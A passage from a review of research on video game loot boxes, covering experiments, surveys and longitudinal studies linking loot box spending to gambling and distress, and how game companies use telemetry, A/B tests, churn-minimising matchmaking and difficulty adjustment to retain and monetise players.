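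In a follow-up with 414 people, Cordes and colleagues started from the most misleading presentation, with combined odds and past winners, and added unbiased information about the results and a statement that the two prizes were not equally likely. People became less optimistic about the jackpot but bid almost as much as before. This complicates the researchers' explanation of their main result, because if inflated beliefs drive the high bids, lowering those beliefs should reduce the bids. The fall in beliefs may have been too small to show up in noisy bids, or past winners may make a lottery attractive in some way that the belief question did not capture.

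Real loot boxes are harder to understand than a lottery with three outcomes. A *FIFA* pack, for example, can contain any of a very large number of footballers, whose in-game prices change daily. Xiao and Newall (2022) argue that most loot boxes are too complex for odds alone to protect buyers meaningfully, but that companies could easily redesign them because they are digital.

PEGI's label "Contains Paid Random Items" is meant to tell buyers that a game sells loot boxes, but consumers appear to understand it poorly, according to Hall, Hall and colleagues (2026) in *Can consumers accurately identify loot boxes and loot box receipts?* None of these experiments tested a spending limit, and a ten-minute session with the researchers' money would be a poor test of one.

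### Whether adults can recognise a loot box

Labels, odds and parental rules all depend on adults being able to recognise a loot box. Some parents first learn of a purchase from an emailed receipt, so they also need to recognise loot box receipts. In an online survey, Hall and colleagues gave 595 adults, most of them American, three tests of ten items each. Half the items in each test were true examples and half were false.

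The first test measured factual knowledge with statements such as "Players can choose what rewards they receive from loot boxes", which is false. The researchers then gave everyone a definition of a loot box and showed them ten screenshots from games, followed by ten receipts. People answered on a six-point scale of certainty.

A simple count of correct answers would reward someone who says yes to everything on the true items, so the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

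d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true examples that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false examples they accept. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a perfect score here was about 2.77. The average d′ was 1.62 for facts, 1.49 for screenshots and 0.97 for receipts. For a person with no bias towards yes or no, these averages correspond to roughly eight correct answers in ten for facts and screenshots, and seven in ten for receipts. Guessing would give five in ten.

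A second measure, the area under the curve, is easier to compare between groups. It is the chance that a person gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen true example than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling them apart perfectly.

| Test | Parents | Non-parents | Non-gamers | Gamers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about loot boxes | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
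| Screenshots | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Receipts | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Parents did slightly worse than non-parents on every test, and people who never play games did clearly worse than those who do. The paper describes consumers as "only slightly above chance", which is accurate for non-gamers reading receipts but understates the other results. The researchers expected gamers without children to have an extra advantage beyond the two separate effects, but did not find one. Only 31 people were both parents and non-gamers, so the study provides little evidence about the group that may need the most help.

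The study compared existing groups, so it cannot show why parents did worse. They may be older, for example, and the analysis did not adjust for age. This matters little for policy, since a parent who misses a loot box is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. The conditions also made the task easier. Participants had just read a definition and knew what to look for, and 87% of them played games at least occasionally.

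Even a parent who understands how random draws work cannot tell from a receipt for *Genshin Impact* crystals whether a child spent the crystals on draws, because the receipt records only the purchase of virtual currency.

### What researchers cannot ask people to do

The most direct test of harm would randomly assign people to play the same game with or without paid loot boxes and track their spending for months. An ethics committee could hardly approve this for children or people with gambling problems, because it would expose them to the losses being measured. Children also cannot give full consent on their own. Researchers therefore study adults and replace real purchases with videos, small lotteries or free boxes.

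One experiment on whether loot boxes encourage gambling shows the drawback of these substitutes. Researchers in Australia had 153 adults play a matching game for 20 minutes. A third could buy random rewards with currency they had earned in the game, a third could buy rewards of their choice, and a third got no rewards. Afterwards, everyone took a standard test of risk-taking in which players earn more as they inflate a virtual balloon but lose those gains if it bursts. The three groups took similar risks. The data were between four and eleven times more likely if the rewards had no effect than if they had one, and players with more gambling symptoms reacted no differently.

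This is good evidence against a quick, general rise in risk-taking, but weak evidence about paid loot boxes. Nobody in the experiment could lose money, and about half the participants had already bought loot boxes, so 20 more minutes may have had little effect on them.

Researchers could still run safer experiments by recruiting adults who already buy loot boxes and randomly giving some of them a protection, such as clearer odds or a spending cap, which would expose nobody to a new risk. Hall and colleagues also want to know how well children themselves can recognise loot boxes and their risks, which researchers could test without any purchases.

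## Surveys, case reports and studies that follow players over time

Surveys, unlike laboratory sessions, can reach players who have spent their own money on loot boxes for years. Psychologists have mostly used surveys to ask whether people who spend more on loot boxes also have more gambling problems, and have usually found that they do. Finding out why is harder, and only a few teams have followed the same players over time.

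### How researchers measure spending and gambling problems

Most surveys rely on players' own estimates of what they spend. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, Zendle and Cairns (2018) asked players to estimate their monthly loot box spending by choosing from 13 bands, from less than $1 to more than $300. Such estimates are rough because players pay in small sums, often through a virtual currency, and have to separate loot boxes from their other purchases. The adults Hall and colleagues tested were only fairly good at picking out loot box receipts.

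Some researchers instead measure how people use loot boxes, most often with the Risky Loot Box Index, which asks players how much they agree with five statements, such as "Once I open a Loot Box, I often feel compelled to open another". Spicer, Close and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the relationships between psychological variables and loot box engagement, part 2*, suggest that the index may be more reliable than spending because players only have to judge whether a description fits them. González-Cabrera, Caba-Machado and colleagues (2024), in *The Mediating Role of Problematic Use of Loot Boxes*, think the index is poorly validated and too narrow. They use an 18-item scale that also covers trouble with family, money, school or work.

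The standard measure of problem gambling is the Problem Gambling Severity Index. It has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether the person has borrowed money or sold something to gamble. Each answer scores from 0 (never) to 3 (almost always), and a total of 8 or more out of 27 puts someone in the "problem gambler" group. The index is a screening questionnaire, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

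### A modest but repeated correlation

Zendle and Cairns ran the first large survey on loot box spending and problem gambling. They posted links on Reddit's gaming pages and received 14,182 responses, of which they kept 7,422 complete ones from adults. They sorted the players into four groups by gambling score. Average monthly loot box spending fell between the $1–$5 and $5–$10 bands for players without gambling problems, and between the $20–$30 and $30–$40 bands for the 104 problem gamblers.

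The severity of players' gambling problems accounted for about 5.4% of the variation in loot box spending, but only 0.4% of the variation in spending on other in-game items. This suggests that problem gamblers do not simply spend more on everything in games. The sample was unusual, though. The invitation mentioned loot boxes and gambling, 89% of the players were men, and 78% had bought a loot box.

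The same researchers therefore surveyed 1,172 players who did not know what the study was about (Zendle and Cairns, 2019, *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*). The figure was 5.1%, almost the same as before. It was 12% among the 1,155 players aged 16 to 18 in *Adolescents and loot boxes*.

*A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) cites a 2021 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of separate studies and found a correlation of r = 0.26 between loot box spending and problem gambling. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so about 7% of the variation in players' spending is statistically associated with their gambling scores.

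A correlation of this size can still matter if a few people do much of the spending. As an invented example, suppose that 50 of 1,000 players have gambling problems and spend an average of $50 a month on loot boxes, while the other 950 average $10. The correlation depends on the gap between those averages, the share of players with problems (p = 0.05), and how much spending varies overall. If the standard deviation of spending is $34, then:

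r = (50 − 10) × √(0.05 × 0.95) / 34 ≈ 0.26

The 50 players make up 5% of the total and supply 21% of the money. The correlation is still modest because most players have no gambling problem and their spending varies a lot for other reasons. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much of a company's income comes from people with gambling problems.

### Four explanations

The correlation has at least four possible explanations. Loot boxes might lead people to gamble by getting them used to paying for random rewards. Gamblers might be drawn to loot boxes because they already like games of chance. A third factor, such as impulsivity, might lead the same people to both. Or the questionnaires might overlap and partly measure the same thing. More than one of these could be true.

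Spicer and colleagues tested the last two with data from 1,495 British adults who bought loot boxes and 1,223 who bought only other game content. Problem gambling, problem gaming, impulsivity and mistaken beliefs about gambling were each linked to riskier loot box use when analysed separately. When the researchers put all the measures into one statistical model with age, sex and income, problem gambling no longer distinguished buyers from non-buyers or predicted riskier use, although it still predicted how much buyers spent. Most of its earlier link with loot boxes came through problem gaming and gambling beliefs, such as the belief that a win is due after a run of losses.

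Impulsivity was a weaker predictor than the shared-trait explanation would suggest. Its link with risky use disappeared in the full model, probably because problem gaming already accounted for it. An earlier survey that Spicer and colleagues describe found that loot box buying and problem gambling remained linked after adjusting for impulsivity, but it did not measure gambling beliefs.

The questionnaires do overlap. The scale of gambling beliefs includes feeling unable to stop gambling, which is close to both a symptom of problem gambling and the compulsion measured by the Risky Loot Box Index. But the full model may also hide part of the effect researchers are looking for, because it holds gambling beliefs constant. Buying loot boxes could teach players that a win is due after a losing streak, and this belief could later lead them to gamble. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities.

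Newer results are also mixed. In *Internet Gaming Disorder, Problem Gambling Symptoms and Mental Health in Spanish Adolescents*, opening loot boxes had no significant link with gambling symptoms after adjustment, but in-game purchases in general did. The survey asked only whether adolescents had opened loot boxes, so someone who had opened one counted the same as someone who had opened hundreds.

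### Following the same players

If loot boxes lead to gambling, people who buy them but do not gamble should be more likely to start gambling later. Brooks and Clark (2022), in *The gamblers of the future?*, tested this by surveying 415 young adults who did not gamble and 221 who did, then again six months later. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling, and they spent more on it. Spending on direct purchases, where the player knows what she is buying, did not predict either outcome after correction for multiple comparisons, which sets a stricter standard of significance when researchers run several tests.

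The study also found signs of the reverse path. Among people who did not use loot boxes at the start, those with more distorted beliefs about gambling later spent more on them.

Palmer, Brooks and Clark then repeated the study in the Canadian province of British Columbia, where the minimum age for gambling is 19. They recruited people aged 19 to 25 who played for at least three hours a week, mainly through local Reddit pages. In July 2021, 317 people completed the first full questionnaire, but the researchers discarded 191 of them, leaving 126. Some had claimed to play a slot machine that does not exist. Another 60 named a recruitment site that the researchers had not used, which suggests that many were bots.

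| | Brooks and Clark | British Columbia replication |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited through | A paid survey platform | Reddit and a university e-sports group |
| Responses discarded in cleaning | 11% | 60% |
| Non-gamblers at the start | 415 | 83 |
| Gamblers at the start | 221 | 43 |
| Median yearly loot box spending, non-gamblers | $13.50 | $15 |
| Median yearly loot box spending, gamblers | $33.50 | $240 |
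| Non-gamblers who gambled six months later | 11.3% | 13% |

Only 54 of the 83 non-gamblers answered again in January 2022, and seven of them had started gambling. Among these 54, each doubling of loot box spending was associated with 31% higher odds of starting to gamble, after adjusting for direct purchases. The result was far from statistically significant (p = 0.118, against a required 0.0125), and plausible values ranged from 10% lower odds to more than double the odds. With only seven new gamblers, one or two different answers could have changed the result.

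The results for gambling spending were clearer. Non-gamblers who had spent more on loot boxes at the start spent significantly more on gambling over the next six months. Direct purchases also predicted gambling spending on their own, but not after controlling for loot box spending.

The researchers then ran a Bayesian analysis, which combined the new data with evidence from the first study. In this analysis, each doubling of loot box spending raised the odds of starting to gamble by 27%. The data were about seven times as likely if loot box spending predicted gambling than if it did not. By this estimate, a player who spent $15 a year would have about 2.6 times the odds of one who spent nothing. The paper presents this as a successful replication, which is generous because, with so few new gamblers, much of the estimate's precision comes from the first study. It is better read as the combined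 result of both studies than as a second, independent confirmation.

The researchers measured gambling by asking "Do you currently gamble?" The question did not mention money, and 35 of the 83 people who said no had gambled before, so some of those counted as new gamblers may have been returning to it. Neither study tested whether loot box buyers went on to develop gambling problems, the harm that worries regulators.

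A larger study, *Loot box purchases and their relationship with internet gaming disorder* (González-Cabrera, Basterra-González and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 2,213 pupils aged 11 to 17 in the Spanish province of Valencia twice, six months apart. About a quarter had bought loot boxes in the previous year. Those buyers were 2.28 times as likely as other pupils to report online gambling in the second survey. The ratio was about 2 for boys and 3.6 for girls.

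That figure overstates what loot boxes could have caused. It includes pupils who were already gambling at the start, when buyers were 2.87 times as likely as non-buyers to gamble. It is therefore better evidence that the two habits continued together than that one led to the other. The researchers did not test whether gambling led to later loot box buying. They also reported that girls who bought loot boxes were more than ten times as likely to show signs of online gambling disorder later. However, only 25 pupils, boys and girls combined, met that threshold in the second survey, and the plausible range for girls ran from about 2 to 49 times.

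*Teens who play video games with gambling-like elements* (Grosemans, De Cock and colleagues, 2025), a Belgian study, dealt with this problem better. The researchers surveyed more than 2,000 gamers aged 10 to 17 and repeated the survey a year later, but only 561 took part both times. They used a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each behaviour in the second survey from both behaviours in the first and so accounts for how much each adolescent was already gambling. Contact with gambling-like elements predicted more gambling a year later, while earlier gambling did not predict more contact with those elements. The effects were modest and were partly explained by a more positive attitude to gambling and a greater intention to gamble.

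The elements in this study included prize wheels, casino-style games played without real stakes, and videos of other people gambling or opening loot boxes, so the result is not about paid loot boxes alone. Anyone who had done one of these things once in the past year counted as involved, and anyone who had bought a single scratch card counted as having gambled. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) said one of the study's novel features was that it followed adolescents over time, since few studies in the large literature do this.

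A shared trait could also explain the link in all of these studies. The comparison with direct purchases makes a general habit of spending a less likely explanation, but a taste for games of chance could explain the link just as well as a gateway effect could. A 15-year-old with that taste can buy loot boxes years before she can legally enter a casino. If she starts gambling once she is old enough, she will appear in the data as a loot box buyer who moved on to gambling, even if loot boxes had no effect on her. A study would need at least three surveys of the same people to begin separating such stable differences from real changes, and these studies had two.

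A British panel study of young adults measured later gambling problems and adjusted for impulsivity. It covered 19 gambling and gambling-like activities, including loot boxes. According to the World Lottery Association's *Forms of Gambling*, an industry summary, the number of different activities a person took part in explained a substantial part of gambling harm, although some products also carried a risk of their own. A loot box buyer with gambling problems may therefore take part in many kinds of gambling, and loot boxes may account for only a small part of those problems.

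### Spending and distress

Gambling problems are only one possible harm, and surveys have found mixed evidence that loot box spending is linked to distress. Drummond, Sauer and colleagues (2020, *The relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming, psychological distress and spending*) surveyed 1,049 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Those who spent more on loot boxes reported slightly more distress. Etchells, Morgan and Quintana (2022, *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*) surveyed 2,728 players and found no such link. Their data were about three times more likely if spending and distress were unrelated than if they were linked.

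In 2025, Drummond and colleagues reanalysed the Etchells data with a different measure of spending. They argued that $50 a month is a very different expense for a player with $60 to spare than for one with $2,000, so they divided each person's loot box spending by their disposable income. Distress was measured with a ten-question scale that doctors use to screen for anxiety and depression. With the new spending measure, a link between spending and distress appeared. People who spent all of their disposable income on loot boxes were about twice as likely to report extreme distress as people who spent none (roughly 54% versus 27%).

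Only about 1.4% of the sample reported spending at least half of their disposable income on loot boxes, and 0.3% reported spending all of it or more. The link remained when the researchers excluded players who spent more than half. After they adjusted for problem gambling, however, the risk fell from double to 1.67 times, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. Gambling problems may therefore account for some or all of the link.

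A survey of players in mainland China used the same method and found no link, even though 3.4% of them reported spending more than their entire disposable income. The survey used a shorter distress scale, which also failed to detect higher distress in some groups that are usually more distressed. The researchers suggest that the scale or cultural differences could explain the mismatch.

Dividing spending by income also has a drawback. The ratio can be high because someone spends a lot or because they have very little money, and poverty is itself distressing. Drummond and colleagues therefore included disposable income separately in their model, but a simple adjustment may miss the strain of having almost nothing left at the end of the month. They also had to drop people who reported no disposable income. Spending relative to income is still the better measure for studying financial harm,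 but the results would be more reliable if researchers had bank or game records instead of people's estimates of both figures.

### What severe harm looks like

*Does the loot box open the door to addiction?* (Inaguma, Misumi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Japanese man in his early twenties whose spending on gacha draws led to his admission to a psychiatric hospital. He was diagnosed with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) at 11. He started playing phone games under the pressure of university entrance exams and found satisfaction in drawing rare items. He played more when he struggled at university, and eventually dropped out. He was spending several thousand dollars a month, some of it on his mother's credit card without her knowledge, and threatened her with violence when she found out.

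The doctors diagnosed gaming disorder and admitted him for a month, with his agreement. They limited him to an hour of games a day and gave him stickers for keeping to the rules. He could exchange ten stickers for a walk with a nurse, so unlike with a gacha draw, he knew exactly what he would get and when. Staff also taught his parents to limit his allowance and not to give in to threats. A year after leaving hospital, he had a part-time job and was playing about three hours a day. His spending had dropped to $500 a month, which is still a lot, but he could pay it from his wages.

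The doctors think the gambling element was probably a major reason he lost control. The case cannot confirm this, because he also had ADHD, which makes impulses harder to control, and he was isolated and failing at university. He might have run into similar trouble with a different game or with gambling itself.

Players' own accounts are less extreme. Fullwood, Spicer and colleagues (2022), in *Loot boxes and problem gambling*, analysed written answers from players who said that loot boxes had led them to gambling or gambling had led them to loot boxes. The players most often mentioned seeking excitement, loot boxes making gambling seem normal, and both being addictive. These accounts show how one activity could lead to the other, and people can notice things about themselves that a questionnaire misses. But people also tend to explain their past as a series of causes and effects.

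Case reports and interviews cannot show how common such harm is. Doctors write about patients who came to hospital, not about players who spend $10 a month without trouble. To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many people bought loot boxes in total. The Spanish school survey gives a rough idea. It had 559 buyers at the start and found signs of online gambling disorder in 25 pupils six months later, so even if all 25 had been buyers, they would have been less than 5% of the buyers. The survey did not measure other harms, such as debt or family conflict.

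### The debate over cause

The association is well established. Researchers have found it in adults and adolescents, in several countries, and among players who did not know what the survey was about. It is small to moderate. In one large sample, it weakened or disappeared, depending on the measure, once researchers accounted for gambling beliefs and problem gaming.

Researchers still dispute whether loot box spending leads to gambling or gambling leads to loot box spending. Drummond and colleagues suspect that each leads to the other, and the first study by Brooks and Clark found some evidence of this, but the Belgian study found evidence only that loot box spending leads to gambling. According to *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, problem gamblers spent less in *Heroes of the Storm* after its makers removed loot boxes, which fits the idea that loot boxes attract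 people who already have a problem. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that finding loot box spending before gambling is only one kind of evidence for a cause, and that researchers also need experiments that change what players can buy.

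## Records and trials from live games

Game companies already run experiments that change what players can buy, and their servers record every purchase. This evidence comes from real play and spending, so it avoids the small stakes of laboratory sessions and the faulty memories that weaken surveys. But outsiders seldom see it, and the trials that companies publish mostly measure how long people play and how much they spend.

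### How unequal spending is

In *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed $4.7 billion that 69 million players spent in 2,873 mobile games over 624 days. The period ran from August 2020 to April 2022, according to Games Globally's *Mobile Game Monetization*, so it includes pandemic lockdowns.

The researchers sorted the games into four groups by how evenly spending was spread among paying players. In "uniform" games, payers spend similar amounts. In "sub-Pareto" games, the top 20% of payers supply about 62% of the revenue, less than the 80% expected under the 80/20 rule. "Quasi-Pareto" games get more of their revenue from their biggest payers but still earn something from everyone. In "hyper-Pareto" games, the top 1% of payers supply about 38% of the revenue.

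*Cracking the Code* (2023), the same team's summary for policymakers, reports that an average payer in the hyper-Pareto group spent $8.26 and the top 1% spent about $1,711 each. The $8.26 must be what a typical payer spent rather than the mean, because the top 1% alone would lift the mean above $17. The games at the extreme were mostly social casinos, which imitate gambling with virtual chips. The top 1% averaged $16,679 each in one casino game and $49 in another. The highest average for any game's top 1% was $66,285, and one player spent more than $2 million.

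Older headline figures make spending look even more concentrated, partly because they count different groups of people. MediaPost's *Mobile Game Revenue* reports that 64% of revenue came from 0.2% of players in one month. Those players were the top tenth of payers, so only about 2% of players had paid at all. USC Today reports that 1% of spenders accounted for 59% of in-app spending, but that figure covers all apps combined, and someone who spends heavily in one game may spend an ordinary amount in another.

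Payment records do not show whether the heaviest spenders can afford what they spend. *Cracking the Code* lists this as a limitation, since someone who spends tens of thousands of dollars may be rich. The records also do not show who has a gambling problem. The surveys that link gambling problems to loot box spending rely on players' own estimates of their spending.

### A game that stopped selling loot boxes

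*Heroes of the Storm*, a free team battle game, sold cosmetic items directly and in loot boxes. Its developer, Blizzard, stopped selling the boxes on 24 March 2019, although players could still earn them. Blizzard gave no official reason. For *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed*, David Zendle surveyed players in the last few days before the change and again about two months later.

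He recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and asked them to estimate how much they had spent on the game in the past month. To catch people who had never played, he asked which of five heroes they had used, two of which did not exist. After all his checks, 112 players remained.

| Gambling score in the first survey | Players | Average monthly spending before | Average monthly spending after |
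|---|---|---|---|
| No gambling problem | 59 | $8.47 | $8.47 |
| Low risk | 29 | $11.37 | $6.58 |
| Moderate risk | 9 | $21.11 | $38.88 |
| Problem gambler | 15 | $83.86 | $48.46 |

Average spending among problem gamblers fell by 42%. They made up 13% of the sample and, by the figures above, accounted for 55% of its spending before the change and 41% after it.

Spending clearly changed differently across the four groups, but the fall among problem gamblers is less certain when tested alone. An ordinary test gave p = 0.029, above the threshold of about 0.012 that Zendle used because he was testing four groups. A rank-based test, which reduces the influence of a few very large spenders, gave p = 0.008. The increase in the moderate-risk group is based on nine people, so one or two large purchases could explain it.

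Zendle's exclusions are a bigger concern. He removed 91 people from the first survey because they reported spending more in a single session than in the whole month, which is impossible. Of those, 58 scored as problem gamblers, compared with 15 in the final analysis. They may have answered carelessly to collect their fee. When he included their answers, spending still fell among problem gamblers (p = 0.028), but it also fell among low-risk gamblers (p = 0.014), and neither result met the stricter threshold.

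The study also had no comparison game that kept its loot boxes. Players often lose interest in a game over two months, and heavy spenders can cut back the most. But if fading interest were the only cause, spending among people without gambling problems should have fallen a little too. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that paid loot boxes draw extra money from people who already have a gambling problem. It cannot show whether the boxes cause such problems, because Zendle measured gambling only once.

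### How companies learn what keeps people playing

Games send their makers a continuous record of what players do, called telemetry. For *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) worked with the maker of a puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*. For every round, the company recorded the level, result, score, number of moves, length in seconds, and whether the player used coins, a booster or real money. The 330,000 players in the study produced 79 million of these records.

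Most newcomers leave such games quickly. In a sample of this game's players, 48% came back the day after installing it and 9% played on day 28. Companies therefore try to identify people who are about to leave while there is still time to change their minds, which is called churn prediction. Analysts take past players, mark which of them stopped for, say, a week, and look for patterns in what those people did beforehand. A common tool is logistic regression, which gives each fact about a player a weight and turns the total into a probability:

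churn risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The x values might be the number of days since the last session and the number of recent losses. The software sets the weights b to best reproduce what past players did. Some companies use a simpler rule. The puzzle game's maker treated players as likely to leave if they were past level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week.

Predicting which players may leave does not show what would persuade them to stay. To find out, companies run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign live players to the current game or a changed version and compare the results.

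Concentrated spending makes revenue hard to test in this way. Suppose one player in 1,000 spends $1,000 and the rest spend nothing, so the average is $1. To detect a difference d between two groups reliably, a common rule of thumb requires this many players in each:

n ≈ 16 × variance / d²

The variance here is about 1,000, so detecting a 10% rise in average spending takes about 1.6 million players per group. Detecting a 10% rise in a next-day return rate of 30% takes only about 3,700 per group. Companies therefore have a practical reason to tune their games for retention even when their aim is revenue.

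An A/B test also costs money while it runs, because half the players get the worse version. Bandit algorithms reduce that cost by moving players towards the better version as results come in. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine, because the problem resembles choosing among several machines with unknown payouts. Suppose 2% of players accept a $5 offer and 3% accept a $4 one. The offers earn 10 and 12 cents per player, so an A/B test that shows each to 50,000 people earns $1,000 less than showing everyone the $4 offer. A simple bandit shows 90% of players whichever offer has earned more per player so far and picks at random for the rest. Once the $4 offer is ahead, only 5,000 in every 100,000 players see the $5 one, and the loss falls to $100.

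Reinforcement learning also accounts for how today's choice affects a person's later behaviour. A published example comes from a bargain shopping app run by the Chinese company Alibaba, which gives users a daily check-in bonus much like a game's login reward. In *BCRLSP*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) trained software on past records to choose the size of each user's bonus, with the aim of maximising next-day returns over a cycle of up to four bonuses. A separate step kept the average bonus within the company's daily budget by giving larger sums to the people whose return depended most on them. In live A/B tests, the system did better than the alternatives.

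### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

In competitive online games, the choice of opponent also affects whether a player returns. Companies usually pair players of similar skill because they assume close matches are the most enjoyable. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed pairing players so that as few as possible stop playing. Four of the seven researchers worked at Electronic Arts (EA), the publisher of the *FIFA* series, and the lead researcher did the work there as an intern.

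Researchers began with records from a popular EA game and calculated how often players stopped playing for at least a week after different sequences of results.

| Last three results, most recent last | Share who stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose Ann has lost her last two matches, Ben has won his last two, and the system is considering pairing them. If Ann wins, her risk of leaving is about 2.7% and Ben's is 4.9%, a total of about 7.6%. If Ben wins, Ann's risk is 5.1% and his is 3.7%, a total of 8.8%. At even odds, the pair's expected total is 8.2%. It drops to 7.8% if Ann has an 80% chance of winning and rises to 8.6% if Ben does. An uneven match that favours the player on a losing streak therefore has a lower expected total risk than a fair one.

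In general, the score for a pair is:

pair's risk = sum over results of P(result) × (player 1's risk after it + player 2's risk after it)

The system uses a standard skill rating to estimate the chance of each match result and a churn model to estimate the risk that players will stop playing. It scores every possible pair of waiting players, then pairs everyone in the way that gives the lowest total risk. There are more than 10⁷⁸ ways to pair 100 players, but known algorithms can find the best one without trying them all.

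Two more players now join Ann and Ben. Cat is as skilled as Ann and has also lost twice, and Dan is as skilled as Ben and has also won twice. Ann and Cat each have an 80% chance of beating Ben or Dan. Skill-based matching would pair Ann with Cat and Ben with Dan, for a total risk of about 16.4%. The EA system would lower the total to about 15.6% by pairing each woman with one of the men, so that Ben and Dan, who had been winning, would each probably lose. The reduction is about 0.2 percentage points per player.

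Chen and colleagues also worked out when equal-skill matching would be best, assuming that well-matched players draw more often and that only the latest result affects the risk that a player stops playing. It would be the best method if a win and a loss together carried more risk than two draws, and the worst if they carried less. In the EA game, however, about 20% of matches ended in draws regardless of the skill gap.

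The researchers then tested the idea in a simulation. They took 36.9 million matches that 1.68 million people had played in the first half of 2016 and built a model of who stops playing. This time "stopping" meant playing no match in the next eight hours, so a player who went to bed counted. They drew groups of 100 to 500 simulated players, paired them by four methods and repeated this 10,000 times for each group size. In groups of 500, the number who kept playing was:

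| Method | Players retained out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Pairing chosen to maximise churn | 258.2 |
| Similar skill | 259.2 |
| Random | 259.7 |
| Pairing chosen to minimise churn | 261.2 |

The best and worst methods differed by three players in 500. On average, the engagement-optimised system kept 0.7% more players than skill-based matching, but in groups of 100 it kept fewer. The paper suggests that the advantage would compound to 15% over 20 matches, but the researchers did not simulate this. Only about half of the simulated players continued after each match, so almost none would be left after 20, and a 15% advantage would amount to very few players.

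A more serious weakness is that the simulation used the same churn model to choose the pairs and to determine which players left. The test therefore shows that the method works if the model is right, but not whether real people behave as the model predicts. The model also assumes that an opponent affects a player only through the result, so it would treat a narrow defeat and a humiliation with the same score alike.

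Chen and colleagues write that a company could tune the same method for "in-game time, or even spending". If tuned for spending, it would pair players according to which match was likely to lead to a purchase.

There is no public evidence that EA used the system in a released game. The company's public denials concern a different technology, dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which software changes how hard a game is while someone plays. EA filed a patent on it in 2016, and TheSixthAxis' *EA promise they're not using their Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment patent in FIFA* quotes the patent's description of changes "undetectable by a user". According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, players later sued the company, alleging that hidden adjustments made their teams seem weaker and so led them to buy more card packs. They withdrew the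 case after EA gave them technical information and access to its engineers. EA's *Fair Play and Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* states that the technology was never in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL* and never will be, but it leaves open how EA chooses opponents.

### Live tests of matchmaking

In early 2024, Activision tested looser skill-based matching on half of the North American players of its *Call of Duty* shooter *Modern Warfare 3* without telling them, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024). Return rates fell for about 90% of players, and people quit more matches partway through, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*.

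An earlier test in *Modern Warfare* (2019) had a similar result. Activision protected only the weakest quarter of players and loosened the matching for everyone else. Players reported having less fun, according to the company's paper, as quoted in Game Developer's *Deprioritizing skill-based matchmaking turned Call of Duty into the bad place*.

These results don't fit the EA simulation, in which random pairing did about as well as pairing by skill. The most likely reason is that the simulation assumes only the result of a match matters. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) explains that people who are badly outplayed tend to quit the match or stop playing multiplayer. The EA data also came from a different kind of game, with one-on-one matches that often ended in draws. A live A/B test of a team battle game in *CUPID* (2024) found that rearranging players into better-balanced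 teams increased engagement, which agrees with Activision's results.

None of this proves that fair matches are the best way to keep people playing. Activision compared close matching with looser matching and did not report testing a system like EA's. A study in the journal *Management Science* found that accounting for recent wins and losses could retain more players than matching by skill alone, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026).

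### Making a game easier for people about to leave

Difficulty adjustment matches the challenge to the player's skill in solo games, as matchmaking does in competitive ones. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) describes a basic system. The developer picks three to five measures of performance, such as deaths or coins collected, and the game compares them with what a typical player would have achieved by that point. If a player has collected 60 coins where 100 would be normal, her score is 0.6. A developer might treat anything from 0.8 to 1.2 as about right, so the game would weaken the enemies or supply more health. Designers try to make the change when she won't notice, for example while a new area loads or after her character dies.

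The usual justification for adjusting a game's difficulty is flow, the absorbed state that people reach when a task is neither too hard nor too easy. Critics suspect that companies instead make games harder so that people pay for help. The raw records from the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied seem to support the critics. Players were more likely to spend money on harder levels (a correlation of 0.55 across 100 levels). Harder levels also drove far more people away (a correlation of 0.88).

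The game had two other obstacles. Players had five lives, which refilled at a rate of one every 30 minutes. From level 40 on, a "gate" every 20 levels stopped them for five days unless they paid coins worth about $1.

The company then ran a randomised experiment on people who were playing less. Each day, the software gave players in the treatment group easier boards if they had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. Pieces of the same colour were 20% more likely to appear together for those closest to 20 rounds, and 100% more likely for those with five rounds or fewer. The control group kept the normal boards.

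| Measure | Normal boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won, first day | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played, first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Rounds in which the player used a booster, first day | 2.3% | 2.0% |
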